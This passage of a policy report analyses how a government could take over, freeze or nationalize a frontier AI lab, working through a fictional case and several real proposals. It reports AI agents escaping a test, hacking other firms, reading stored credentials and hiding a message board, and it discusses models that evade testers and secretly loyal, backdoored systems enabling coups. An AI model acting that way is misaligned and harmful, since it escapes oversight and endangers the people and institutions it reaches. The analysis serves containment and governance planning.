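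New Consensus calls this an "automatic transformation", but two steps depend on human judgment. The council must designate the company, and someone must decide that it is likely to fail. The report does not name that official, set a test for likely failure or describe any appeal to a court. It also uses "receiver" and "conservator" for the same takeover, although shareholders keep their shares in a conservatorship and would lose them under this proposal. Since the state would own the company with no date for returning it, this is nationalization through receivership.

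The report's strongest argument against ordinary bankruptcy is that a liquidator, whose job is to pay creditors, has little reason to keep a hospital's AI system running. New Consensus also warns that a foreign buyer might get the weights, data brokers might acquire users' private conversations, and a surviving AI giant might buy the failed lab. These arguments mainly assume a Chapter 7 liquidation, but a large lab would more likely use Chapter 11 and keep operating. Congress could also restrict sales of weights and user data without taking over the company, and the report itself proposes a mandatory national-security review of any sale.

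The plan would do little about a lab that is solvent but dangerous. FDIC-Tech could not have acted after the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI was not failing. Even after a collapse, its powers would be designed to preserve and share models, and would include overriding a company's arrangements to destroy data on insolvency. That makes sense for a useful medical model, but the report gives FDIC-Tech no instructions for a model it ought to delete.

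### Who would pay, and what owners would get

New Consensus promises that taxpayers would pay nothing. Technology companies would pay premiums into a Digital Stability Fund, with higher rates for those with heavy debts, dangerous models or poor safety records. A tax on advanced chips and large training runs would provide more money. Basing premiums on safety is a good idea because a reckless company would pay higher premiums long before any crisis.

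The report does not set the rates or estimate how much the fund would need. The only levy it details, for the banking half of the plan, is a 0.05 per cent surcharge on the largest banks' deposits, which it estimates would raise $15 billion to $20 billion a year. That estimate is hard to believe, because raising even $15 billion at that rate would require $30 trillion of deposits, far more than all American banks hold.

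An AI fund would also have a weaker funding base than the FDIC's. Thousands of banks pay into deposit insurance, and most of them survive any given crisis. The AI levy would depend on a much smaller group of companies, many of which invest in one another, as New Consensus points out. A crash large enough to ruin one lab could leave the others unable to pay. The costs would also continue after the takeover, because a change of ownership would not make the models cheaper to run. The report puts OpenAI's loss in a single quarter of 2025 at $12.5 billion.

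New Consensus proposes valuing a failed company by its assets so that the state does not overpay. The state would count equipment at its current liquidation price, add patents and software that have already earned money, and subtract debts. It would count nothing for reputation or expected profits. If a lab had spent $60 billion on chips and data centres that would now sell for $20 billion, and owed $45 billion, its value would be minus $25 billion before adding any qualifying patents and software.

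| $ billion | New Consensus's method | What a buyer might pay |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 20 | 20 |
| Software and patents with past earnings | 10 | 10 |
| A finished model not yet on sale | 0 | 15 |
| Customers, staff and name | 0 | 5 |
| Debts | −45 | −45 |
| Left for shareholders | −15, so nothing | 5 |

In this example the shareholders lose $5 billion that the market would have paid them. New Consensus defends its similar plan for banks by arguing that shares in a failed company are already worthless. That is often true after a collapse, but FDIC-Tech could step in when failure was only likely. Owners could then claim fair market value, which Congress cannot lower by putting a different formula in a statute. Ignoring hype is reasonable, but the method also prices a finished model at zero, and that model may be the main thing the state wants.

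The lenders might do much better. New Consensus would have the government take on the company's senior debt, which must be repaid first, in exchange for the shares. If all $45 billion were senior debt, the state would owe $15 billion more than the company is worth under the plan's own valuation method, and the fund would have to cover the gap. The plan is designed to end bailouts, but in this case it would rescue the banks and private lenders that financed the boom. A receiver could avoid this by leaving part of the debt behind, as the FDIC plans to do with the bonds of a failed bank's parent.

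### National laboratories and stranded data centres

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose splitting each company in two if investors abandon it. Its research and product teams would become something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight. Its computing would become a public utility under local or regional ownership, like water or electricity. They point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs.

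The essay doesn't identify a law that would permit this, set a price or say whether public ownership would ever end. Schneier and Sanders also weaken their case by arguing that leading models lose their value within months and that free competitors are only a few months behind. If so, the public would lose less from a lab's collapse than they suggest, and a government that bought the lab would have to keep paying for new models to maintain its value.

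They reply that the staff are the valuable part, yet they would match salaries to the civil service and let anyone who is dissatisfied leave. New Consensus takes more care to keep staff. It would tie pay to private-sector rates, capped relative to the median worker's pay, and replace share options with bonuses linked to public benefit. Neither plan can make researchers stay, but competitive pay would at least give them a reason to.

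The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, has a more limited plan in which the government would buy data centres stranded by a crash. Buying from willing sellers would require funding from Congress but no power to seize property, and the labs would keep their models, staff and boards. The government would gain computing capacity for universities and public agencies, though chips age quickly and a data centre bought cheaply may still be expensive to run.

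These plans would be needed only if a crash comes. Asad Ramzanali, the centre's AI policy director, argues in Tech Policy Press' *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* that even if all current technology spending moved to AI, the industry's revenue would still fall short by hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He concedes he could be wrong about how quickly businesses will adopt AI.

### The case against government control

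In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both outright government ownership of AI companies, which he calls "hard" nationalization, and government shareholdings or profit-sharing deals, which he calls "soft" nationalization. He objects to both because he thinks people learn which ideas work when companies are free to try them in a market and fail. He argues that officials who own AI companies would instead have to choose which firms and technical approaches deserve support, and that their choices would affect free speech as well as innovation. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

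This objection is weaker against a temporary stop order, which can come from a general rule and does not change who owns the company. New Consensus could also reply that it would step in only after a company had failed in the market. But its plan would then make private labs that had managed their finances well pay a levy to keep the failed company running as a public rival, which might offer similar services at subsidized prices. Thierer's worry about competition applies directly to that arrangement, and New Consensus does not address it.

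Some on the left also oppose bailouts. Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, urges policymakers to prepare now to resist rescue demands from large technology companies. *No More Bailouts*, by Epstein and Jarsulic, adds that the Trump family's involvement in the AI industry makes a rescue more likely. New Consensus shares their aim, but a government that had promised to keep every important AI service running would find it hard to refuse a lab's lenders in a crisis. A public commitment to let shareholders and lenders take their losses, with a narrow plan for essential services, would carry less risk of a bailout.

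The proposals that transfer the most control provide the least outside review. All four powers to halt a developer involve a court, but none gives the government custody of the weights. The two plans that would give the state an entire company do not mention a judge. In the table, "blank" marks a point that a proposal leaves open.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Court review | What the state receives | End date |
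|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | D.C. Circuit, afterwards | Nothing | Blank |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Federal courts in Washington, afterwards | Nothing | 45 days, or 90 days for a final order, renewable on a fresh finding |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent threat to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Before the order | Nothing | Not reported |
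| ARI | Present or imminent severe harm (threshold blank) | Senior officials (offices blank) | The government must go to court within 72 hours | Nothing | 72 hours without a court petition; length of an extension blank |
| New Consensus | A designated company is failing or likely to fail | TechSOC designates; who finds failure is blank | Blank | Shares, management, weights, data and compute | None; conversion is permanent |
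| Schneier and Sanders | The company fails in the financial markets | Blank | Blank | The whole company, in two parts | Blank |

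## A receivership of a frontier lab, worked through step by step

This example assumes that Congress has passed a takeover law for frontier labs, modelled on bank receivership. The receiver takes on all the powers of the lab's directors and shareholders, can move the business into a bridge company, and can hold suppliers to their contracts for 90 days, as the FDIC can at a bank. On a Friday, the government uses the law to take over Larkfield, a fictional lab whose newest model escaped from a test and broke into other companies' computers. Larkfield's managers had ignored an order to suspend the model.

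Larkfield has 5,000 staff and $30 billion in cash. Each month it earns $5 billion, pays $4 billion for compute and spends $0.5 billion on everything else. These figures are made up, but the obstacles the receiver meets come from real companies, mainly Anthropic, which had to disclose its contracts and share structure when it went public in November 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, and $69.8 billion of its purchase and lease commitments fall due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It has about 5,300 staff, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. Larkfield is slightly smaller and has much less cash than the $131.8 billion Anthropic held in September.

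### Friday evening: securing the weights

The receiver's most urgent job is to stop anyone from copying the model. If it has two trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, the weights are a two-terabyte file, and anyone who copies that file has the model. It fits on a portable drive, and a ten-gigabit connection can send it out of the building in less than half an hour. A bank's receiver doesn't face this risk with loans, because copying a loan file doesn't transfer the loan.

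The safest sequence is to first cut outgoing connections, then preserve the activity logs, and then replace the access keys, the codes that let people and programs reach the weights. Larkfield's cloud providers can lock its accounts themselves, which is better than relying on managers who have just ignored an order.

Programs also hold keys to a lab's systems. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack also gained administrator access to OpenAI's internal systems and read hundreds of stored credentials. The agents' activity had earlier crashed a server, and OpenAI erased their improvised message board when it rebuilt the machine. Larkfield's receiver should therefore replace every key, including those that only software uses, and copy the logs before anyone restarts anything.

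The receiver next searches for copies of the model besides the main file, including backups, earlier versions saved during training, and working copies on thousands of rented servers. Anthropic runs its work on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, so a search there would cover several companies' data centres. The lab itself may be unable to access some copies. Anthropic told a court in 2026 that it could not see or change the models it had delivered to the Pentagon.

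Suppose Larkfield's inventory lists 40 storage sites and the receiver finds all 40. There could still be another site that the inventory doesn't list. Logs record a copy only if somebody made it by a monitored route and nobody altered the logs afterwards. Traffic records are better evidence. If the servers that hold the weights sent out only 300 gigabytes in the past month, neither a full copy nor one compressed to a quarter of the size can have left over the network in that time. But someone could have carried a drive out of the building, or made a copy the month before.

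Rivals may also have learned from the model without its weights, by training their own models on its answers. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers breaking its terms of service, a group that probably includes other AI labs training on its models' answers. The receiver can secure Larkfield's weights file, but cannot remove what other models have already learned from the model's answers.

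### Saturday: compute that belongs to other companies

Anthropic's cloud providers own the data centres and chips that its models run on (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Under the same arrangement, the receiver can easily stop Larkfield's model by asking the providers to switch off the servers. To keep anything running, the receiver needs the providers' cooperation and has to keep paying them.

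Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft whether or not it uses the cloud capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports that the Amazon contract runs to April 2036 and that Anthropic can cancel it only if Amazon materially breaches it. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895 billion.

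Its agreements with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, carry a different risk because either side may leave on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, has said that it would be willing to take the capacity back, though he expected the opposite. SpaceX also owns a rival AI developer, so leaving might let it both regain the capacity and weaken a competitor.

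Suppose Larkfield has a similar contract. The 90-day stay would keep the supplier from leaving at first, but a rule against clauses triggered by a takeover does not remove the supplier's right to leave for any reason. If the law also bars suppliers from giving notice during the stay, Larkfield can count on the chips for 180 days. If it doesn't, the supplier can give notice on the first day, and Larkfield may lose the chips when the stay ends.

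The receiver might want to end some contracts too. Under bank law, when the FDIC repudiates a lease, the landlord gets no rent for the remaining years. If Congress copied that rule and courts treated rented compute as a lease, the receiver could avoid tens of billions of dollars in payments, and the loss would fall on cloud companies and the lenders that financed their data centers. That would be hard to justify at a solvent lab, which can afford to compensate them.

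Contracts like these also discourage a lab from pausing on its own. An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that Congress should license frontier developers and create a power to pause training that can't be overridden by "take-or-pay" contracts, which charge for unused capacity. Such a law could release Larkfield from its payments, but somebody else would have to cover the cost of the data centres.

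Larkfield also has no separate research site that the receiver could close. Anthropic runs its computing as a single pool, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least two-thirds of it goes to training, research and internal use and at most 27 per cent to serving customers. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* reports that the company's own software assigns jobs to chips. To stop research without cutting off customers, Larkfield's receiver would need engineers who understand similar software. Stopping research would free many chips but save little money, since the lab would still owe the rent.

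Larkfield also rents a cluster in another country from a local firm. A US order does not bind that firm, so the receiver needs help from a local court. The managers appointed to run Nexperia could not get such help in China. Until that help arrives, the newest weights are safest if the foreign cluster never held a full copy of them, and Larkfield had to decide that years earlier.

### Sunday: what to switch off

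Anthropic had only one evening to comply with the government's order in June 2026. Larkfield's receiver controls the systems and has the whole weekend to check whether each one can act without a person's approval and who would be hurt if it stopped. The receiver might decide as follows.

| System at Larkfield | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that work on the lab's own code and servers | Stop at once | They hold keys and could copy weights or hide evidence |
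| Training of the next model | Save the state and pause | The new model may have the same flaw, and engineers can resume the run later |
| Customers' agents on the newest model | Stop within hours, with a warning | An agent cut off while moving a hospital's records could damage them |
| Chat and writing tools on the newest model | Move to the previous model | Customers lose some quality but keep the service |
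| Medical and emergency services | Keep on the previous model, with staff watching | An interruption could injure people |
| Safety tests of the newest model | Continue on isolated machines | The receiver has to find out what went wrong |

It makes sense to stop internal agents before investigating. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a test on 27 June but advised that it did not need to be stopped. After the agents crashed a server on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later. An unnecessary stop would have delayed OpenAI's testing by a few days.

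The previous model may not be safe. OpenAI's agent ran partly on a model the company was already selling. Larkfield's receiver would have to test the older model over the weekend and might have to leave everything off on Monday.

The lab also loses business with every hour of interruption. Kahn points out that Anthropic's customers can often reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Mint reports that 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. If Larkfield sells in the same way, those companies also have to move their customers to the older model, and they could just as easily offer those customers a rival's model.

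### Monday: staff who can resign

The FDIC offered Silicon Valley Bank's staff extra pay, but a similar offer would tempt fewer people at Larkfield. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, writes that a surprising share of the core researchers already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, so researchers there can join a rival whenever they like.

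Much of what the lab's researchers know is not written down. Experiments sometimes succeed for reasons nobody understands, and researchers choose settings for a training run partly by intuition. The receiver can order staff to hand over documents, but it loses this kind of judgment when a researcher leaves.

In jhallard's imagined confrontation, the government forces a lab to remove a model's refusals. Employees don't strike, but they stop working late, write more formal messages and protect themselves with paperwork, so the new version takes twice as long as usual. Within a month three or four important researchers leave, probably starting with those who work on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), and the resulting reorganizations slow everyone else. By the end the government controls a lab that is no longer at the frontier, and the model it fought for was a "depreciating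 asset" from the start.

This is a thought experiment, and a former lab employee may overestimate how hard lab employees are to replace. But Meta's experience supports its conclusion. The company hired leading researchers from rivals for tens of millions of dollars each and, in jhallard's account, still did not catch up with the best American labs.

The argument applies mainly to a receiver who wants the lab to keep inventing. Larkfield's receiver needs perhaps 200 of the 5,000 employees to keep the newest model off and the older one running, chosen because they know the access controls, the serving software and the safety tests. Some of them may be glad to help. In jhallard's story, the alignment researchers leave first because the government is making them remove safeguards, whereas at Larkfield they would be repairing a model that their managers had refused to suspend.

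Shares may matter more than bonuses for keeping employees. If the receiver cancels Larkfield's shares, employees immediately lose much of their pay and have little reason to stay. In a conservatorship the shares survive, so employees still gain if the company recovers. Keeping the shares is also fairer when the lab is solvent.

This dependence on staff could shrink. Jhallard thinks a lab that relies on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, while one with 15 executives overseeing automated research would be much easier for a government to manage. Anthropic's models already wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to Mint. But a receiver who needs fewer engineers depends more on the model. If Larkfield's newest model writes most of its code, freezing it takes away the tool the remaining engineers use to repair everything else. They would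 have to work with the older model or let a rival's model read Larkfield's code.

### If Larkfield had gone bankrupt instead

Suppose Larkfield's model had behaved well but the company had run out of money and gone into ordinary bankruptcy. *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, finds almost no cases that show how courts would treat a company whose main asset is a model. The failure of the start-up Builder.ai in 2025 gave little guidance because that case was largely about alleged fraud.

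A trustee in bankruptcy collects everything the company owns, which would normally include the weights, and sells it to pay creditors. Buyers can take assets "free and clear" of most earlier claims. The law most plausibly protects the weights as a trade secret, and only while they stay secret, so bidders will offer less if they suspect a copy has leaked. The trustee has to prefer a careless buyer who offers $10 billion to a careful one who offers $9 billion, unless another law blocks the sale.

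Licences are harder to sell. Suppose Larkfield has paid a publisher $200 million for a non-exclusive licence to use the publisher's archive. Courts have held that a company may not transfer such a licence to a buyer without the owner's consent. In the federal circuits that include Delaware and California, a bankrupt company may be unable even to keep the licence if the law would forbid a transfer, whether or not anyone has proposed one. Two other circuits stop the company from keeping the licence only if it intends to transfer it. Whether Larkfield keeps its licence could therefore depend on where it files for bankruptcy. A takeover law could avoid the problem by copying the FDIC's power to transfer contracts without anyone's consent.

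### Seizing the votes instead of the company

A government without a takeover law might try to take control of a lab through its shares, since several labs separate voting power from ownership.

Anthropic has gone furthest. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two classes of control shares that carry no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds the Class T stock and can elect and remove four of the seven directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Four of the founders can normally decide how to cast those votes. The Class A shares sold in November carry one vote each, and their holders cannot outvote the founders even if they all agree.

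NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive. The directors it elects could, however. Thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, so someone who held only the Class T stock would not have secure control of the company.

At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation owns about 26 per cent of the company but appoints all its directors and can remove them. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and its chair has testified that the committee twice formally asked for a delay. Not For Private Gain doubts that the foundation can supervise the company closely. It found no public sign of staff dedicated to the task, and all but one of the foundation's board members also sat on the company's board.

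| Company | Who chooses the board | What a custodian would have to take |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust chooses four directors and the founders' share decides the other three | The Class T stock and the Class F share |
| OpenAI | The foundation | The foundation's power to appoint and remove directors |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 13 per cent of the stock and 61 per cent of the votes | Zuckerberg's voting shares, which also control Facebook and Instagram |

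Porcaro (2026) argues in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that such arrangements make a lab cheap to seize. The paper first considers a company with 100 million shares at $2 each. The government could take all of them for $200 million, or take 51 per cent for $102 million and still choose the directors. That method would fail at Anthropic, because a 51 per cent stake would have cost about $560 billion at the sale price of $83 a share, and the founders' share would still have outvoted it.

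Taking the two classes of control shares would be enough to control Anthropic, however, and neither class has a right to any profit. Because control of Anthropic is clearly valuable, Porcaro expects a court to award some compensation for these shares, though perhaps far less than the company's full price. He thinks the other shareholders would have a surprisingly weak claim. They bought into a public benefit corporation, a form of company whose directors may put a stated public purpose ahead of profit, and the prospectus warned them that the trust might act against their financial interests.

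Porcaro himself sees several obstacles. Shareholders would sue, engineers might leave, judges might distrust such a novel method, and a president who acted alone might need approval from Congress. The price is also uncertain, because compensation depends on what a willing buyer would pay and there is no market for these shares. If a buyer would pay 10 per cent of the company's $1.1 trillion value for control, compensation would be $110 billion.

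A more serious difficulty is that the discount depends on what the government does next. If it runs Anthropic much as before, the other shareholders lose little. If it switches off the main product and the shares lose 40 per cent of their value, or $440 billion, investors have a much better argument that the government has in effect taken their property too. Porcaro concedes that they would have an easier case if the government shut the company down. Seizure is therefore more likely to be cheap for a government that wants to use a lab than for one that needs to stop a dangerous model.

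Seizing shares might not give the government lasting control either. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would still have to follow Anthropic's public benefit purpose if an outsider obtained the Class T stock. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which the company buys back the Class F share for nothing. If the founders resigned in protest, the government might therefore lose its vote after about 18 months, though nobody has tested how these clauses apply to a seizure.

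Under a takeover law, Larkfield's receiver needs none of this, because the powers of every class of shareholder pass to the receiver together. Control shares then matter most at the end of the receivership, when somebody has to decide whether to return them to the founders who ignored the order.

### What a freeze costs

A receiver can lock up the dangerous model's weights and keep the company alive by selling older models, or it can shut everything down. A full shutdown is simpler and probably safer for the first few days, but Larkfield cannot afford it for long.

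Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single index of model ability. In its 2026 figures, frontier models improve by about 14 points a year, or 1.2 points a month, and the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, are about four months behind. If Larkfield's newest model was at the frontier on the Friday of the takeover, it led the best open models by about 4.7 points.

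The table assumes that progress continues at the same speed and that Larkfield releases nothing new. If Larkfield sells nothing, it loses $4.5 billion a month, which is its compute bill plus its other costs. If it keeps 60 per cent of its sales through older models, it takes in $3 billion a month and loses $1.5 billion.

| Length of the freeze | Points behind the new frontier | Points ahead of the best open model | Cash lost, everything off ($ billion) | Cash lost, older models on sale ($ billion) |
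|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days, like the June 2026 controls | 0.7 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 45 days | 1.7 | 2.9 | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| 90 days | 3.5 | 1.2 | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| 4 months | 4.7 | 0 | 18 | 6 |
| 1 year | 14 | −9.3 | 54 | 18 |

If the receiver shuts everything off, Larkfield's $30 billion lasts less than seven months. The receiver would then have bankrupted a lab that had a dangerous model but was solvent. If older models stay on sale, the money lasts 20 months, and longer if the receiver can rent out idle chips. A short freeze weakens the lab's technical position very little. After a year, the lab would have to catch up with its rivals and even with models that anyone can download for free.

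These numbers are rough. An average of many tests is weak evidence about any one danger, and open models may be further behind at hacking than at mathematics. Larkfield would also lose less ground if its researchers could keep working on the next model while this one was locked.

The four-month lag also limits what a freeze can achieve. If Larkfield's model is dangerous because of what it can do, such as finding software flaws, an open model may be able to do the same within about four months, and no order can recall it. The freeze gives defenders time to repair the software that attackers would target. If the model is dangerous because of how it behaves, for instance because it evades its testers, an equally capable open model may not have the same fault. That is a good reason to keep Larkfield's model locked until someone can fix it.

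### Four ways out

Returning Larkfield to its shareholders should be the normal outcome, since the company was solvent when the government took it. Outside testers would first have to find that the fault is gone or that the model is securely locked. New directors would also have to replace those who ignored the order, which means suspending the founders' control shares or giving their votes to someone else. If the old board returns, the government may soon face the same problem again.

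A sale is quicker, but there are very few potential buyers. Jhallard counts three or four private organizations that can build models at the frontier, whereas thousands of banks could in principle have bought Silicon Valley Bank. Each of those labs would gain from removing a competitor. Cloud companies could afford to buy a lab, but Infobae reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft already invest in Anthropic, sell it compute and compete with it. A sale would also pass the dangerous weights to a new owner unless the receiver excluded them from the deal.

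The receiver could instead break Larkfield up. One buyer takes the customers and the older model, another takes the compute contracts, and the researchers form a separate company. Unlike a factory, a model can be copied and given to every successor. That may help competition, but every extra holder is another place from which the weights can leak.

Deletion suits a model that nobody can make safe. The receiver can prove that the known copies are gone but, as on Friday, not that no others exist. Larkfield's researchers also remember how they built the model and might build something similar within months if they had enough chips. The owners may also need the weights as evidence in a lawsuit against the seizure. The receiver could instead encrypt the file and divide the key among several holders until the appeals are over, so that nobody can use the model but the decision remains reversible.

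The best result for Larkfield is probably for the receiver to lock the newest model, keep the older ones on sale, and return the company under a new board after about four months, at a cost of about $6 billion. This depends on having a safe older model, a cooperative cloud provider and enough staff who stay, and the receiver can arrange very little of that after Friday evening.

### A living will for a lab

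Larkfield's weekend suggests what a lab should put in a living will, the kind of plan that large banks already write for their own failure:

- A register of every place where the weights are stored, with a limit on how fast data can leave it. At ten megabytes a second, a two-terabyte file needs more than two days to get out.
- A spare set of access keys, divided between two outside holders so that neither can use them alone.
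- Compute contracts that oblige the provider to serve a receiver who pays, bar it from leaving for at least six months, and state what a pause would cost.
- A list of running agents, with their permissions and the order in which to stop them.
- An older model that can take over essential services, and a yearly drill in which it does so for an hour.
- The names of the staff needed to stop the models safely and of those needed to keep services running, with money set aside to retain them.
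- An account of who elects the directors and of any control shares that would lapse after a takeover.

The drill matters most, because a lab can easily write that its older model is ready to take over when nobody has tested whether it can. Cloud providers would charge more for contracts they cannot leave, but the lab would at least know the price in advance, while it can still decide whether to depend on a single supplier.

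A plan this detailed would also help a thief, or an official who wanted control of the lab for improper reasons. The regulator needs to know that the register exists and that the drills succeed, but doesn't need the storage locations or the keys. The lab could keep those and leave a sealed copy with a court, which would open it only after a lawful order.

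## Who could order a takeover, and what would restrain the custodian

In the Larkfield example, the takeover law already existed, the model had plainly escaped, and the receiver was honest. A real legislature can't count on any of that. It has to decide which facts justify a takeover, who judges whether those facts exist, and what stops the custodian from misusing the model afterwards.

### Four possible triggers

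Bank regulators can at least measure a bank's capital, although Silicon Valley Bank's capital did not indicate that it was about to fail. Nobody has even an imperfect equivalent for the danger of an AI model. The table compares four triggers that a law for labs might use.

| Trigger | Can officials measure it? | Likely false alarm | Who could manipulate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insolvency | Fairly well, from missed payments | A cash shortage that new investors would have covered | A government that cancels its contracts, or a supplier that cuts off compute |
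| A dangerous capability without adequate safeguards | Poorly, because results depend on the test | A model that scores highly but gives attackers little they lack already | Officials who choose the test, or a lab that trains its model to pass |
| An uncontained incident | Well, once someone outside the lab finds the damage | An ordinary hack in which the hacker used an AI tool | A rival that provokes the incident, or a lab that hides it |
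| Unlawful seizure of the company by insiders | Very poorly, because the conspirators hide it | A quarrel between directors and executives | A losing faction, or officials who want different managers |

Insolvency is the easiest trigger to prove, but it isn't evidence that a model is dangerous, and the government can cause it. A ban like Defense Secretary Hegseth's on contractors doing any business with Anthropic could have ruined a weaker company if it had held. An insolvency trigger would then have let the same administration take that company over. A statute should rule out a takeover when the government's unlawful act caused the insolvency.

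A capability trigger most directly addresses what worries people about AI, but tests can be wrong. Suppose regulators test 100 models a year, and two are too dangerous for the safeguards around them. The test catches nine in ten dangerous models and wrongly flags one in twenty safe ones. On average, it flags 1.8 dangerous models and 4.9 safe ones a year, so nearly three-quarters of the alarms are false. That error rate is acceptable for ordering more tests, but far too high for replacing a company's management. Requiring a second, equally accurate and independent test to flag the model too would reduce false alarms to about one every four years. The actual improvement would be smaller, because two tests of the same model tend to make the same errors.

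A capability trigger could also discourage labs from being honest. The Cairo Review argues that by announcing that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, Anthropic conceded the central premise of state control, that some models are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. If managers could lose their jobs because their lab gave such a warning, they would have a strong reason not to give one.

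An uncontained incident is better evidence because something has happened outside the lab. If the company has already stopped the breach, it may justify a fine or a stop order but not new management. A rival could pose as a customer and steer a model into an attack, so investigators would need records from the cloud provider as well as from the lab and its accuser.

The insider trigger is the hardest to apply. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, and he returned as chief executive within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Nobody had broken the law, but each side could have told a regulator that the other was seizing the company. A usable trigger would need evidence of a specific crime, such as hacking or secretly altering models the company had sold.

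Bank law suggests a fifth trigger that avoids many of these problems. Regulators can seize a bank that defies a final cease-and-desist order. Similarly, a law for labs could allow a takeover only if the lab disobeyed a stop order that a judge had confirmed. Officials can check whether a model is still running far more easily than they can measure how dangerous it is. Officials could still cheat by issuing an order that no company could obey, so the judge should also have to find that compliance is possible. This trigger doesn't work against insiders plotting in secret, because the stop order would warn them.

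### Why a stop order may not be enough

A stop order leaves the weights and the access keys with the people who received it. If they refuse to comply, a court can fine the company and jail its chief executive for contempt, but a deputy could keep the model running in the meantime. Cloud providers can switch off the servers they rent to a lab, but the lab may own some data centres or move the weights to a provider abroad. The managers could also stop selling the model and keep using it internally, where no customer would notice. A custodian with the directors' powers can read the logs, replace the keys and instruct the staff. That is the strongest argument for a takeover power, especially when the managers themselves are the danger.

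The power might also rarely be needed. Executives who know they will lose control of the company if they disobey have a reason to obey, just as a bank's owners have a reason to raise capital before a receiver takes over.

Supporters can also argue that without a law the state will improvise. According to an essay in The Cairo Review, cloud providers, labs, intelligence agencies and White House officials appear to have made up a decision process as they went along in the dispute over Fable 5. The essay also reports that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, and describes this as an early sign of contingency planning.

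This argument favours a new law only if the law allows less than officials would otherwise do. Truman lost the steel mills because no statute authorised the seizure, and a broad takeover law would deprive a lab's owners of the argument the steel companies won with. Congress would therefore have to make the statute the only route to a takeover, as the FRONTIER Act would do for orders based on imminent catastrophic risk.

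### What the custodian acquires

Unlike a failed bank's loans, a frontier model can help its holder break into computers, sort through millions of intercepted conversations and write propaganda tailored to each voter. If the custodian keeps a copy of the model or its output, it can still use that copy after returning the company.

The fullest account of the danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the research group Forethought. They argue that anyone who wanted to seize a country in the past needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, who could refuse. Advanced AI could remove this check in three ways. Leaders could replace these people with AI systems personally loyal to the leaders. Developers could build in secret loyalties, so that a system passes its tests and later acts for whoever planted the loyalty. A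 small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them for hacking, weapons design, persuasion and planning.

Company insiders could use the last two methods. A chief executive might train a hidden loyalty into models that the armed forces later install, or have the company's best unreleased model plan a campaign against the government. A government takeover of the company could interrupt either plot if officials discovered the plot in time. The custodian would still have to check the models for hidden loyalties, which nobody can reliably detect today.

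A head of state attempting a coup would more likely begin by replacing soldiers and officials who might refuse his orders. He already commands the army and the police, so he mainly needs AI systems that will obey him. A lab that insists on its own limits, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, is an obstacle. A custodian with the directors' powers could remove those limits by signing a new contract. A takeover law would therefore make a coup by a head of state easier, even though it would help stop one by insiders.

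Davidson and his co-authors recommend spreading access to the strongest systems among several parties, auditing models for secret loyalties, and having governments buy from more than one supplier. A takeover reduces the number of independent suppliers. If the seized lab were well ahead of the others, the custodian alone would have access to the best model.

A president bent on abuse might not need this law, however. While several labs sell similar models, he can buy from the one that sets the fewest conditions. A takeover power therefore adds only modest danger when the leading labs are close together, but much more when one is far ahead. But that is also when insiders could do the most harm and when the case for the power is strongest.

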